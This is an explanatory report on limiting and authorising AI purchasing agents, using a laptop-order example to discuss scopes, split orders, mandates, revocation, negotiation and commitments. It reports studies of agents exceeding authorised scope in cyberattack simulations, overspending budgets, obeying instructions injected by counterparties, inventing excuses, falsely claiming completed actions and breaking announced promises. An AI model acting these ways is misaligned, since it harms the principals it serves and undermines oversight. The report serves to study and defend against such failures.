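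Often an agent cannot be certain that all four conditions hold. Armesto and Kolb therefore give a second version, in which the probability that they all hold must reach a threshold α, which can rise with the severity of the action, R(a):

Pr[σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)] ≥ α(R(a))

If the laptop agent is 98% sure of each of the four conditions, and they are independent, it is only about 92% sure that all four hold. That might be enough to draft an order but not to send one.

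The threshold works better for uncertainty about facts, such as whether a quote is still current, than for uncertainty about authority. An agent that is 99% sure the manager has approved A's order will sometimes be wrong and place a $46,000 order that nobody approved. It could avoid that risk by checking the approval record. The $10,000 limit requires no estimate, because $46,000 is plainly over it. Armesto and Kolb acknowledge that an agent's probability estimates can be badly calibrated and that a policy can authorise something harmful. They report no tests of their framework.

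### Why declared intent can only narrow a scope

The designers of delegation systems also need a rule for combining limits from different sources. In *Bounded Agents*, a scope lists the resources, types of action and classes of data that an agent may use, along with the combinations of actions that it may not perform. When two scopes meet, the agent keeps only what both allow and has to observe the bans from both:

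combined scope = (resources₁ ∩ resources₂, actions₁ ∩ actions₂, data₁ ∩ data₂, bans₁ ∪ bans₂)

For spending, this means that the lower limit applies. If a clerk who may spend $2,000 asks the laptop agent to buy something, the agent may spend only $2,000 for her, even though its own limit is $10,000. Otherwise she could get round her limit by going through the agent. Likewise, the laptop agent could give a helper agent no more authority than it has itself. Sharma and Shah (2026) propose the same rule for delegation between agents in *The Agent Operating System (AOS)*, but they have not tested their design empirically.

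The purpose that the user declares at the start of a session does not expand the agent's authority. If the agent has a limit of $10,000 and the user declares "buy $46,000 worth of laptops", the limit is still $10,000. When the agent's authority is missing or unclear, the system refuses the action.

The rule that intent only narrows what an agent may do has one exception. A declared task can lift a ban on combining two types of action if it explicitly calls for both. For example, a system might forbid an agent to read confidential files and send external e-mail in the same session, but allow it when the task is to send a contract to the office's lawyer. The agent still needs permission for each action, and the model cannot change the exception once the session has started.

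*Bounded Agents* reports benchmark tests but no field trial. Enforcing the rules lowered agents' completion rate for legitimate tasks by 13.9 percentage points, or by 8.6 points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions.

### Five orders of eight laptops

The agent may not order 40 laptops from A for $46,000, because that order lies outside its envelope. But it could buy the same 40 laptops in five orders of eight, each of which would cost $9,200 and fall inside the envelope.

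Armesto and Kolb therefore require a whole sequence of actions to pass a test, as well as each step. In their example, an organisation may let an employee draft payments and approve payments, but forbid her to do both for the same payment. Conversely, a supervisor may approve a whole sequence that includes steps the agent could not otherwise take. If the manager approves A's order in two instalments of $23,000, the agent may place both.

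*Bounded Agents* bans combinations of different actions, but this would not stop the five orders, because they are all the same type of action. A ban on placing two orders in a row would stop them, but it would also block two unrelated $200 orders. The office needs to keep a running total and decide what to include in it.

| Limit | Effect on the five orders | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| $10,000 per order | The agent can place all five | It never stops a split purchase |
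| $10,000 per session | The agent can place only one | The agent can start a new session |
| $10,000 per month | The agent can place only one | It also stops an unrelated $3,000 order in the same month |
| $10,000 per purchase need | The agent can place only one | Someone has to judge which orders meet the same need |

*Bounded Agents* has the same weakness as the per-session limit, because it keeps its record of earlier actions only until the session ends. The total also has to cover every agent that buys for the office, or five agents could place one order each and together exceed the limit.

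An agent might split an order without trying to evade a limit, for example because five teams each asked for eight laptops on different days. A limit on the total would still stop the second order, which seems right because the manager presumably wants to know about a $46,000 expense however it came about.

### Broad mandates or case-by-case approval

A *payment mandate* is a record of someone's authority to take or make payments. The most familiar kind is the direct debit mandate, in which a customer allows a company to collect money from her bank account. Under the European SEPA scheme, the mandate lapses if the company collects nothing for 36 months, and a consumer can reclaim a payment within eight weeks without giving a reason.

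Google's Agent Payments Protocol, as announced in September 2025, applies the idea to software agents. A user who is present signs a "cart mandate" for exact items at an exact price. A user who will be away signs an "intent mandate" that sets conditions, such as a maximum price. The finance manager could sign for 40 laptops from A at $46,000, or for any laptops that meet her conditions. Her signature is evidence that she agreed, so A would not have to take the agent's word for it. But it doesn't settle what a vague condition covers or show whether she has since changed her mind.

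Approving each order gives the manager more control but takes more of her time. Suppose each request costs $50 in staff time and the agent places 100 small orders a month. Asking about all of them would cost $5,000. If a bad order costs the office $1,000 on average, asking is worthwhile only if more than 5% of the orders are bad and she catches every one. If she is tired and catches only half, more than 10% would have to be bad. For the $46,000 order, where a mistake might cost $10,000, asking is worthwhile if there is more than a 0.5% chance that she would catch a mistake.

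Asking too often can also weaken her control. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that people who receive too many requests tire of them and start granting broad permissions that the system remembers. Armesto and Kolb propose measuring both how often an agent acts without authority and how often it asks unnecessarily, since an agent that always asks is safe but useless.

A broad mandate avoids case-by-case approval, but nobody can write one that covers every case. "Laptops from approved suppliers, at most $48,000 in total, delivered by 30 June" leaves open whether the agent may buy refurbished machines, pay in advance or sign a three-year service contract. If the agent may do anything the mandate doesn't forbid, it may sign the contract, but if it may do only what the mandate allows, it has to ask about each of these things, and the office has to approve cases one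 by one again.

A sensible compromise is to base the agent's authority on how easily the office could undo an action. The agent could have a broad mandate to request quotes and place orders it can cancel for free, but ask before paying in advance or signing a long contract. Armesto and Kolb's threshold works similarly if severity accounts for whether an action is reversible.

### How often agents exceed their scope

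Language-model agents sometimes exceed limits stated in their instructions. On 28 September 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. A supply-chain attack reaches its target by tampering with something the target relies on, such as software it installs.

OpenAI, by contrast, reports that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour. Both findings could be correct, because a model may overstep less often in ordinary coding and more often when its task is to attack computer systems. OpenAI also notes that its results are limited because models may recognise that they are being evaluated.

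Models other than Astra also break rules. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* lists five models that broke the rules of AISI's cybersecurity tasks in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, including Sol at 12.6%. These figures include shortcuts and workarounds as well as explicitly prohibited actions.

In a separate incident, agents that AISI was testing acted against real people and organisations. AISI found 19 actions outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and Sol took the other two in a single run. According to OpenAI, the instructions listed the networks the agents could attack and several they could not. But nobody had told the agents how they could use the open internet, which AISI considers a possible contributing cause.

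None of these figures measures how often a purchasing agent would exceed a spending limit, since the tasks involved coding or breaking into computer systems. But they are a good reason not to rely on the model to enforce its own limit. The office can make the ordering system reject any order above $10,000 that has no matching approval.

### Acting on permission that has lapsed

An agent may also act on permission that is no longer valid. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* calls this authorisation decay. An expiry date helps only partly, because the task may finish or change before then. If the manager approves A until the end of June and the office then moves its deadline to 15 June, the approval has not expired, but the reason for it no longer applies.

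Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Consent Outlives Context*, found that approvals in production coding agents can remain in force after the task or session for which the user gave them. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) finds many mechanisms for granting and checking permissions but almost none for withdrawing them during use or letting them expire. Systems usually do not detect that the user's consent has lapsed.

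Even after the principal withdraws permission, some of it may remain in effect elsewhere. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may already have passed work to other agents, scheduled jobs or outside services. Suppose the laptop agent schedules A's order for Monday morning, and the manager revokes the agent's authority the Friday before. If the scheduled job has its own credentials, it can still place the order after the agent has been stopped.

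The office could prevent this by making each approval valid for one order, with a fixed supplier, total and delivery date, and by having the ordering system recheck the approval when it sends the order. Monday's check would show that the manager had withdrawn her approval. Limiting the approval to one use would also stop the agent from ordering the same 40 laptops twice. The check has to happen before A accepts the order, because revoking the agent's authority afterwards would not release the office from its debt.

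## Negotiating without being bound too early

The laptop agent may negotiate an order of any size, so it can try to get a lower price from A before it asks the finance manager to approve anything. But it could write something to A that amounts to placing the order. Some messages only gather information, while others create a debt if the other side says yes.

### When each side becomes bound

| Move | Example | What it changes | Who is bound |
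|---|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | The office asks whether A could deliver before 20 June | What the office knows | Nobody |
| Proposal | The office offers $1,090 a laptop | A can now create a contract by accepting | Nobody until A accepts |
| Counter-proposal | A asks for $1,130 instead | The office's offer lapses, and the office can accept A's | Nobody until the office accepts |
| Conditional offer | The office offers $1,120 if A delivers by 18 June | A can create a contract, but only with that date | Nobody until A accepts the date too |
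| Acceptance | A agrees to $1,120 and 18 June | The offer becomes a contract | Both sides |

A counter-offer can end an existing offer. In the English case *Hyde v Wrench* (1840), a seller offered a farm for £1,000 and the buyer replied with £950. The seller refused, and the buyer then agreed to pay £1,000. The court held that there was no contract, because the buyer's counter-offer had ended the original offer. If A's quote of $1,150 is a firm offer, the laptop agent takes the same risk when it replies with $1,090. Asking whether A would consider a lower price leaves the quote open.

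An offer containing the word "if" can also bind the office too early. "We will buy at $1,120 if you deliver by 18 June" lets A bind the office by agreeing to the date. "We would buy at $1,120 if our finance manager approves" does not, because the manager still has to decide. Until she approves, the agent can safely send only the second message.

*A Coupled Operational Semantics for Goals and Commitments* (Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith, 2019) treats an offer as a conditional commitment. A merchant who offers coffee for $9 already has such a commitment, although the customer owes nothing. The merchant can cancel the commitment without violating it as long as the condition hasn't been met, which comes close to the legal rule that people can usually withdraw an offer until someone accepts it. In this model, an agent can consider a goal privately and indefinitely, but a public act creates a commitment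 at once.

### The Contract Net and the bidder's problem

Reid Smith's *The Contract Net Protocol* (1980) gave computer scientists a standard way to organise these moves. Smith wanted a network of processors to share out tasks without a central controller. Applied to the laptops, his protocol has three stages:

1. The office *announces* the task. The announcement says who may bid (approved suppliers), what the task is (40 laptops by 30 June), what a bid must contain (a price and a delivery date) and when bidding closes.
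2. Each supplier compares the announcement with its other work and may send a *bid*.
3. After the closing date, the office compares the bids and *awards* the contract to one supplier.

Suppliers decide which announcements to answer, and the office decides which bid to take. Smith's processors all belonged to one system, so a broken promise delayed that system but didn't leave one owner with another's losses. Between separate companies, the moment when a bidder becomes bound matters more. Sandholm and Lesser (1995), in *Issues in Automated Negotiation and Electronic Commerce*, pointed out that a protocol can place this moment at the announcement, the bid, the award or later. FIPA, a body that wrote specifications for software agents, later standardised a version of Smith's protocol that makes bids binding, so a bidder owes the work as soon as the other side accepts.

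Binding bids tie up the bidder's capacity. Suppose agent A has 40 laptops in stock, three buyers each want 40, and A has an independent one-in-three chance of winning each contract it bids for. If A bids for only one, it has a 33% chance of selling its stock. Bidding for all three raises this to 70%, but also gives A a 26% chance of winning at least two contracts and owing laptops it doesn't have.

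If bids don't bind, A can bid for all three and turn down any contract it can't fulfil, but then its bids are unreliable. If A chose at random among the buyers that picked it, each of those buyers would have about a 30% chance of being turned down, perhaps after it had already rejected D. Schillo, Kray and Fischer (2002) called this the eager bidder problem and proposed a confirmation step. The buyer asks its preferred bidder to confirm, and the bidder is bound only once it does. If it refuses, the buyer asks the next one. This takes more messages, and the buyer may still not get its first choice.

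The laptop agent has the same problem from the other side. It can ask both A and D for better prices, but if it sends each a firm offer and both accept, the office has bought 80 laptops.

### The most worth paying A

*Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines a *reservation price* as the highest price a buyer will pay or the lowest a seller will accept. In *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026), an experiment on honesty in bargaining, it is the price at which an agent can always trade elsewhere if the talks fail. The office can buy from D if its talks with A fail. A's order at $46,000 is worth the same to the office as D's at $47,200, so the office should buy from D if A charges more than $46,000. Its reservation price with A is therefore $46,000, even though the budget is $48,000.

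Suppose the lowest total A would take is $43,600, or $1,090 a laptop. Any total from $43,600 to $46,000 is then acceptable to both sides. At the midpoint of $44,800, or $1,120 a laptop, the office pays $1,200 less than its limit and A receives $1,200 more than its minimum.

A better offer from D would shrink this range. If D cut its price to $1,170, the most the agent should pay A would fall to $45,600. If D cut its price to $1,080, that maximum would fall to $42,000, which is below A's floor, so no deal with A would make sense. The agent should therefore find out D's best price before it bargains with A.

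Nothing forces the two sides to settle at the midpoint. In a model that the economist Ariel Rubinstein published in 1982, they take turns to propose, and each round of delay multiplies the value of a deal to each side by a factor δ below 1. If both know the range and both factors, the side that proposes first should get this share of the gains:

first proposer's share = (1 − δ₂) / (1 − δ₁δ₂)

δ₁ is the first proposer's discount factor and δ₂ is the other side's. If both are 0.9 and the office goes first, it gets 52.6% of the $2,400 and pays about $44,740. If A is in a hurry to clear its warehouse and has a factor of only 0.4, the office gets 93.75% and pays $43,750. In practice, neither side knows the other's limit, so each must guess it from the offers.

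Suppose the agent now thinks A would accept $1,120. What it may write depends on whether A's answer could bind the office.

| Message to A | Result if A says yes | Approval needed first? |
|---|---|---|
| "Would you consider $1,120 a laptop?" | The office knows A's price | No |
| "Could you hold 40 laptops at $1,120 until Friday while we seek approval?" | A has made an offer, which the office may accept or decline | No |
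| "We will buy 40 laptops at $1,120." | The office owes A $44,800 | Yes |

Replying "Agreed" to a firm offer from A also needs approval first, since that reply alone would create the debt. The second message is the most useful because it gives the manager time to approve A, the $44,800 price and the 20 June date. Under the US Uniform Commercial Code, a merchant that promises in a signed document to keep an offer open can't withdraw it during that time, for up to three months. A may refuse to promise this, since it would have to set aside 40 laptops for a customer who might not buy them.

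### Exchanging reasons as well as prices

Two agents that exchange only prices cannot discover that they have misunderstood each other's needs. Parsons, Sierra and Jennings (1998), in *Agents that Reason and Negotiate by Arguing*, therefore let BDI agents send critiques and explanations along with their proposals. In their example, one agent wants to hang a picture and asks another for a nail, but the second refuses because it needs the nail to hang a mirror. The first explains that a mirror can also hang from a screw, and offers its own screw in exchange. The second agent still wants to hang its mirror, but it changes its plan and gives up the nail. It could instead have argued for the opposite conclusion or disputed one of the first agent's premises.

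Kraus, Sycara and Evenchik (1998), in *Reaching Agreements through Argumentation*, model arguments meant to change another agent's intentions. Their agents can appeal to common practice, a past promise or the other agent's self-interest, point out that the other agent has acted differently before, promise a reward, or make a threat. They make threats only after trying milder arguments.

Giving reasons could also help the laptop agent. If it tells A that the office values early delivery, A might find it easier to deliver on 15 June than to cut its price. Delivery five days earlier is worth $600 to the office and might cost A very little. But an explanation can reveal the agent's limit. If A knows D's quote and learns that each day is worth $120, it can work out that the office will pay up to $46,000.

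The reasons may also be false. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which language-model agents traded employees' belongings, one agent blamed a late reply on moving house. Anthropic suspects that the model was playing the part of a human. That excuse was harmless, but an invented lower quote from D could lead A to cut its price.

### Overspending and unequal agents

Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated but Risky Game*, had nine language models buy from and sell to one another and copies of themselves. The 20,250 negotiations covered 50 real products and five budget levels, from 20% above the retail price to 20% below the seller's cost. Buyers had instructions to reject any price above their budget, but they exceeded it in 0.36% (GPT-4o-mini) to 11.76% (Qwen2.5-7B) of negotiations. No model overspent when its budget covered the retail price, so Qwen2.5-7B must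 have overspent in about 20% of the negotiations with a tighter budget. Sellers sold below cost in 0.31% to 7.91% of negotiations.

More capable models make this mistake less often. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations over a quantity and a total payment, and told the agents to refuse any contract that would lose them money. In the main experiment, each of nine models negotiated with a copy of itself. One side accepted a losing contract in 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, 0.6% between mid-tier models and none between flagship models. Two older models without built-in reasoning accounted for nearly all the failures. Liang and Xu recommend an automatic profit check for weaker models. The office could also protect itself this way, with a program that rejects any total from A above $46,000 before the agent accepts it.

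Even an agent that stays within its limit may get a poor price if the other side uses a better model. Zhu and colleagues compared 39 deals that several pairs of models had all completed. Against the strong model DeepSeek-R1, weaker models paid 1 to 2% more as buyers and received 7 to 14% less as sellers than DeepSeek-R1 did in the same role. On a $44,800 order, 2% is about $900.

People may not notice such a difference. For Project Deal, Anthropic gave 69 employees $100 each and let their agents trade without asking for approval. In the run that counted, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. Anthropic also ran three parallel markets, two of which gave some people the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 instead of Claude Opus 4.5. Across all four runs, Opus sold the same item for $2.68 more on average than Haiku, and paid $2.45 less when buying. These differences are large relative to the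 median price of $12, but people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on prices.

A generally stronger model is not always the better negotiator. Liang and Xu found that GPT-5.2 got a larger share of the gains than the smaller GPT-5-mini as both buyer and seller. But Qwen3-Max, a flagship model, kept only 27.3% of the gains when it sold to flagship models from other companies. The experiment could explain only 15% of the differences in how the gains were divided, and 90% of that explained portion was due to how patient the prompt told each agent to be. The office should therefore test a model as a buyer, with the prompt the office will use, before choosing it.

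Agents may also accept a proposal before comparing the alternatives. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua et al., 2025) simulated markets with up to 100 customers and 300 businesses, all represented by language models. Between 60 and 100% of the time, the customers' agents chose the first proposal they received. But the order of businesses in the search results made little difference to several of the stronger models. This suggests that the agents choose the first proposal because they act before the others arrive, which a closing date for proposals, like the Contract Net's, would prevent.

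### Revealing the limit

Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tested 17 open-weight models that negotiated refunds, bills, sales and similar matters for a simulated user. Each agent had a secret limit, which it disclosed in 2 to 80% of episodes, depending on the model. Liu measured the effect of disclosure with a simple rule-based agent that normally secured 70% of the available gain. Adding one sentence that stated the agent's limit reduced its gain to zero. This is the worst case, because Liu had programmed the other side to offer exactly the disclosed limit and never improve on it.

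Real counterparties may be less ruthless. In Project Deal, an agent said it could spend up to $100 on a bicycle, and the seller's agent asked for $75 and settled for $65. But in Zhu and colleagues' experiment, some buyers disclosed a generous budget, and the seller raised its price to match, so they paid more than the retail price. If the laptop agent tells A that it can pay $46,000, it may lose the $1,200 it would have saved at the midpoint.

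Mentioning the $48,000 budget could be worse. Zhu and colleagues found that buyers with large budgets tended to accept any price within them. If the agent accepted $47,000 from A, it would stay within budget, but the office would be $1,000 worse off than if it had bought from D.

An agent can also give away its limit without stating it. *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation* (2026) gives the example of an agent buying health insurance with a secret budget of $3,000. The agent's concessions shrink as it nears its budget, so the insurer can guess where it will stop. If the laptop agent offered $43,000, $45,000, $45,700 and $45,900, A could guess a limit of $46,000. The paper proposes adding randomness to the offers, which made such guesses 43 to 50% less accurate while 90.4% of negotiations still succeeded.

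### Mistaking a tentative yes for an acceptance

"$1,120 works for us" could mean that the office accepts the offer or only that its agent likes the price. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4o to decide whether each buyer's message was an acceptance, so a misreading could have turned an encouraging remark into a purchase. Bansal and colleagues avoided this by making acceptance a separate action, in which the customer's agent sends a payment that names a particular proposal. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) similarly gives agents separate moves for proposing a price, accepting a standing offer and rejecting it.

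Liu's agents also accepted offers through a separate action. They could accept good offers on their own but had to ask the user about offers closer to the limit. Depending on the model, they still agreed to a deal or shared a protected document without the required approval in 2 to 23% of episodes. Agents can also get the terms wrong. Liang and Xu found four contracts in which GPT-4o-mini had entered the price per unit instead of the total payment. An order with that error would offer $1,120 to A for all 40 laptops.

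A supplier may also act on a remark that was never an acceptance. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a study of negotiating agents, counts it as a failure when an agent says specifically what it will do and then does something else without warning. The other side need not have accepted anything, as long as it could plausibly have relied on the statement. If the laptop agent writes "I'll send the order tomorrow", A may turn away another customer tonight. The agent should instead write that it likes the price but is not placing an order, and that any order needs the finance manager's approval. It should read A's messages just as carefully, and not turn D down because a salesperson at A writes "That should be fine".

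### Adopting the other side's goal

An agent that can change its plans in response to reasons can also end up working for the other party. In the example of the nail and the screw, the second agent changed its plan because the new one served its own goal equally well. But sometimes an agent adopts an aim that belongs only to the other party.

The crudest way to cause this is to put instructions in a message. When Liu's simulated counterparties told the agent to accept an offer or reveal personal details, the models obeyed in 5 to 57% of episodes. In *Magentic Marketplace*, a business that hid instructions in its description could often get every payment from customers using GPT-4o or either of two smaller models, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected.

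Ordinary sales talk is harder to filter out, because some of it is relevant. Suppose A writes that its sales quarter ends on Friday and it badly needs the order by then. The agent may infer that A would accept a lower price, but helping A meet its sales target doesn't benefit the office. If A offers $400 off for an order by Friday, the agent should count the $400 and ask the finance manager whether she can decide by then.

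## Making a commitment to someone else

Suppose A refuses to lower its price, the finance manager approves A's original quote, and the agent orders 40 laptops for $46,000. When A accepts, it owes the buyer the laptops and the buyer owes it the payment. But the order may not make clear who has to act first or whether either side can back out.

### The parts of a commitment

Telang and colleagues write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent). The debtor has to bring about the consequent if the antecedent comes true. The obvious way to write the laptop order is as two commitments, each of which depends on the other:

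C(A, office, the office pays $46,000, A delivers 40 laptops by 20 June)

C(office, A, A delivers 40 laptops by 20 June, the office pays $46,000)

A commitment can be in any of these states:

| State | How a commitment reaches it |
|---|---|
| Conditional | The debtor creates it before the antecedent is true |
| Detached | The antecedent comes true |
| Satisfied | The consequent comes true, whether or not the antecedent has |
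| Expired | The antecedent can no longer come true |
| Violated | After detachment, the consequent becomes impossible or the debtor cancels |
| Terminated | The debtor cancels before detachment, or the creditor releases the debtor |

The debtor can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later.

Written this way, the order doesn't oblige anyone to start. If A waits for the money and the office waits for the laptops, 20 June passes and neither side has violated anything. Suppose A agrees to deliver first. Its commitment then needs no condition, so its antecedent is simply "true" and it is detached from the start. The office's commitment needs a due date, because otherwise the office could put off paying for ever without violating it:

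C(A, office, true, A delivers 40 laptops by 20 June)

C(office, A, A delivers 40 laptops by 20 June, the office pays $46,000 by 20 July)

If A delivers on time, it satisfies its own commitment and detaches the office's. If it doesn't, it violates its own commitment and the office's commitment expires, so the office owes nothing.

This version still has a flaw. The office's commitment stays conditional until the laptops arrive, so the office could cancel on 15 June without violating it, even if A had already packed the boxes. That rule suits an offer that nobody has accepted, but not an accepted order. We can fix this by making A's acceptance the antecedent:

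C(office, A, A accepts the order, the office pays $46,000 by 20 July if A delivers by 20 June)

The commitment now detaches when A accepts, and cancelling on 15 June would violate it.

An agent's commitments can also conflict with one another. Telang and colleagues call a set of commitments inconsistent if all the antecedents could come true together but the debtor could not then bring about all the consequents. If A has 40 laptops and promises all of them to each of two buyers, its commitments are inconsistent, because both buyers might order. Telang and colleagues write that a cooperative agent will not take on such commitments. By that standard, the airline that sold 120 tickets for 100 seats was not cooperative, although Singh regards its commitment to each passenger as real.

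### Whether a promise needs an intention behind it

Singh objected to defining commitments by what the parties believe, both because of cases such as the forgotten lift to the airport and for a practical reason. In the 1990s, the main languages for messages between software agents defined messages by the sender's mental state, so an agent could properly inform another only of something it believed. Singh argued in 1998 that nobody outside the agent could test whether it followed such a rule. A public commitment is easier to check. If A and the office disagree about the laptops, an arbitrator can read the order, the delivery note and the bank statement without knowing what either agent intended.

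The philosopher John Searle gave intention a larger role. In *Speech Acts* (1969), he listed conditions for a promise that is not defective. Among other things:

- The speaker says that she will do something in the future.
- The listener would prefer her to do it, and it isn't obvious that she would do it anyway.
- She intends to do it, which Searle called the sincerity condition.
- She intends her words to put her under an obligation to do it.

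By these conditions, if the laptop agent tells D "We will buy 40 laptops" only to keep D from selling them to someone else, its promise is defective.

However, a defective promise can still bind. J. L. Austin had already distinguished failed attempts to perform an act, as when someone with no right to marry a couple goes through the ceremony, from acts done in bad faith. He put insincere promises in the second group. Searle agreed that they are promises, and revised his condition so that the speaker takes responsibility for having the intention, whether or not she has it. If a promise required a real intention, a debtor could escape its obligation by proving that it had lied.

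The two sides disagree less than it first appears, because under both accounts an insincere debtor can be held to its promise. But the mental account also explains a fault that the public account does not. If the agent promises to buy from D but does not intend to, and the manager later happens to choose D, the agent satisfies the commitment but has still misled D.

The public account needs a rule for which words count as a promise, since an agent can also write "We will buy 40 laptops" in a draft or a role-play. Telang and colleagues leave this to the social norms in force. They also assume that debtor and creditor always agree on the state of a commitment. In practice, A's acceptance may cross with the office's withdrawal of its offer, and the two sides' records will then differ.

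### How goals and commitments affect each other

In Telang and colleagues' model, a goal is *inactive* while the agent considers it and *active* while the agent pursues it. The agent can suspend or terminate the goal; otherwise, it succeeds or fails. One event can affect both a goal and a commitment. When A delivers the laptops, the office achieves its goal of having them and A satisfies its commitment. But terminating a goal has no effect on any commitment.

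The model has two kinds of rules. *Life cycle rules* are compulsory and keep the states up to date, for example by marking a commitment as satisfied once the agent believes that the laptops have arrived. *Practical rules* suggest how an agent might respond, and designers choose which ones to include. Telang, Singh and Yorke-Smith (2023), in *Maintenance commitments*, and their earlier paper describe patterns that would look like this in the laptop case:

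| Situation | What the agent may do |
|---|---|
| The office wants laptops but cannot make them | Promise to pay A if A delivers them |
| A has promised to deliver laptops | A adopts the goal of delivering them |
| The office drops its goal before A accepts its offer | Cancel the offer, unless it serves another goal |
| The office's offer to A expires and it still needs laptops | Make a new offer, perhaps to D |

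The 2019 paper proves that, under certain conditions, agents that follow a suitable set of these rules will *converge*, which roughly means that each agent's goals and commitments come to match. For example, the office would stop offering to pay for laptops it no longer wanted, and A would adopt the goal of delivering what it had promised. The proof has to restrict what agents may do, because an agent that can drop any goal or commitment at any time may never converge. It also assumes that messages arrive at once and that no agent passes a commitment on to another.

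Even then, convergence doesn't show that anyone gets what they were promised. The 2023 paper states that it does not model whether the agents' actions succeed. If A's lorry burns on the way, A's goal fails and A violates its commitment, so the two are still consistent even though the office has no laptops. The result is useful for finding programs that lose track of commitments, but it tells us little about whether a supplier can deliver.

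The 2023 paper also adds commitments to keep something true over time. Earlier models expressed these as promises that a condition would always hold, so any lapse was a violation. A *maintenance commitment* instead requires the debtor to preserve the condition, or restore it if it fails, until an agreed end point. If A promised to keep the 40 laptops working for three years, A would have to repair any that broke, but a breakdown would not by itself be a breach. The contract should still set a time limit for repairs, or A could leave a laptop broken for months and claim that it was going to fix it.

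### Promises that the agent cannot keep

Tang and colleagues define an *empty commitment* as a promise to act after the current turn that nothing in the agent's tools or runtime can carry out. A turn is everything the agent does between receiving a message and handing control back to the user. Someone who knows how the agent is set up can identify an empty commitment as soon as the agent makes it, whereas a broken promise only shows up later. There are three types:

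| Type of failure | Example | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | "I'll email you the summary" | A tool that sends e-mail |
| Temporal | "I'll remind you tomorrow" | A way to run again tomorrow |
| Agentive | "A colleague will call you back" | A way to pass the request to a colleague |

Tang and colleagues tested the four small models in five setups. They also counted false claims ("Reminder set") and feasible promises made without the necessary tool call. The 45.9% failure rate without tools consisted of 37.2% empty commitments and 8.7% false claims. These are the rates for a general assistant that had no information about when it would run:

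| Tools | Replies that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory between conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus a way to send tickets to human staff | 23.7% |

Each of the last three setups adds only one ability and mainly prevents the failures that come from lacking that ability. With a scheduler, the models almost stopped making impossible promises to act later, but they still promised to send e-mails.

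Without tools, the failure rate ranged from 35.5% for Qwen3.5 9B to 59.7% for Ministral 3 14B. Llama 3.1 8B failed in half of its replies, but when it had a scheduler it backed 77.1% of its replies with a call, while each of the other models did so in less than half of theirs. Without tools, the models failed less often as customer-support agents (30.6%) than as general assistants, but 27.3% of their promises as support agents were impossible ones about what other people would do, compared with 1.3% as general assistants. An office whose agent speaks for a purchasing department should probably expect more promises like "the finance manager will sign by noon".

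Without tools, GPT-6.1 Sol failed in 4.4% of replies. It usually avoided failing by saying that it couldn't do what the user asked. In 5,860 replies across all the setups, it never claimed to have done something it hadn't. When it had a scheduler, it set up the action in only 34.8% of replies and often asked the user a question first.

Besides giving the models facts about their runtime, Tang and colleagues tried two stronger fixes. One is a "capability card" that also instructs the model to call the right tool or say no. The other uses an automatic checker to find faulty replies and has the model rewrite them. The table includes unnecessary refusals because a fix can also make a model refuse things it could have done. The figures for the card and the rewriting are the rates without a fix plus the reported changes.

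| Fix | Failures without tools | Failures with a scheduler | Unnecessary refusals with a scheduler |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.9% | 14.8% | 6.9% |
| Facts about the runtime | 25.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Capability card | 5.3% | 10.4% | 15.7% |
| Checking and rewriting | 3.4% | 2.3% | 7.7% |

Rewriting looks best here, though it raised unnecessary refusals by 5 percentage points with the memory tool. It also never adds a missing tool call, so a model that promised a reminder without scheduling it will now tell the user there is no reminder. This is more honest, but the reminder still doesn't get scheduled.

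The failure rates depend heavily on the checker. Two people labelled 300 replies, and the checker caught 92% of those they considered failures, but they agreed with only 69% of its flags. It often treated an honest refusal or a clarifying question as an empty promise. If we count all these disagreements in the models' favour, the 45.9% failure rate falls to at least 31.5%, which is still high. The comparison with GPT-6.1 Sol is weaker, because that model graded itself and ran with different settings. The checker also tests only whether the model called a suitable tool, so a promise of a reminder at nine passes even if the model schedules it for ten.

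Every request in the test invited a promise, but few requests in ordinary use do. In a sample of ChatGPT conversations from 2023–24, the checker flagged 2.7 empty commitments per 1,000 replies, and people confirmed only 7 of the 49 they reviewed. Most of the others were in text the user had asked for, such as a story or a draft e-mail. Users of purchasing agents will ask for later action much more often, so the low rate gives the office little reassurance.

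### Breaking promises when it pays

An agent may also break a promise that it could easily have kept. Two 2026 experiments tested this with simple games. In one game, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. A cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, while an expensive one costs $8 and gives $10 worth. If everyone orders the cheap dish, each diner comes out $3 ahead. If one of them switches to the expensive dish, the bill rises to $16:

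gain from switching alone = 10 − 16/5 = $6.80

The other four now gain only $1.80 each. If all five switch, each gains $2, so everyone would do better if they all kept to the cheap dish.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, told nine models that they had publicly announced a move in one of six such games, then asked what they would do. On average, the models departed from the announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, ranging from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. They broke their word 72.9% of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, compared with 38.4% when their gain harmed the group.

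Most of the models' written reasoning showed little awareness that they were breaking a promise. The prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so this is weak evidence about whether they had noticed. The models had not chosen the announcements themselves, and the prompt told them to maximise their own outcome, so a person in the same position might not feel bound either.

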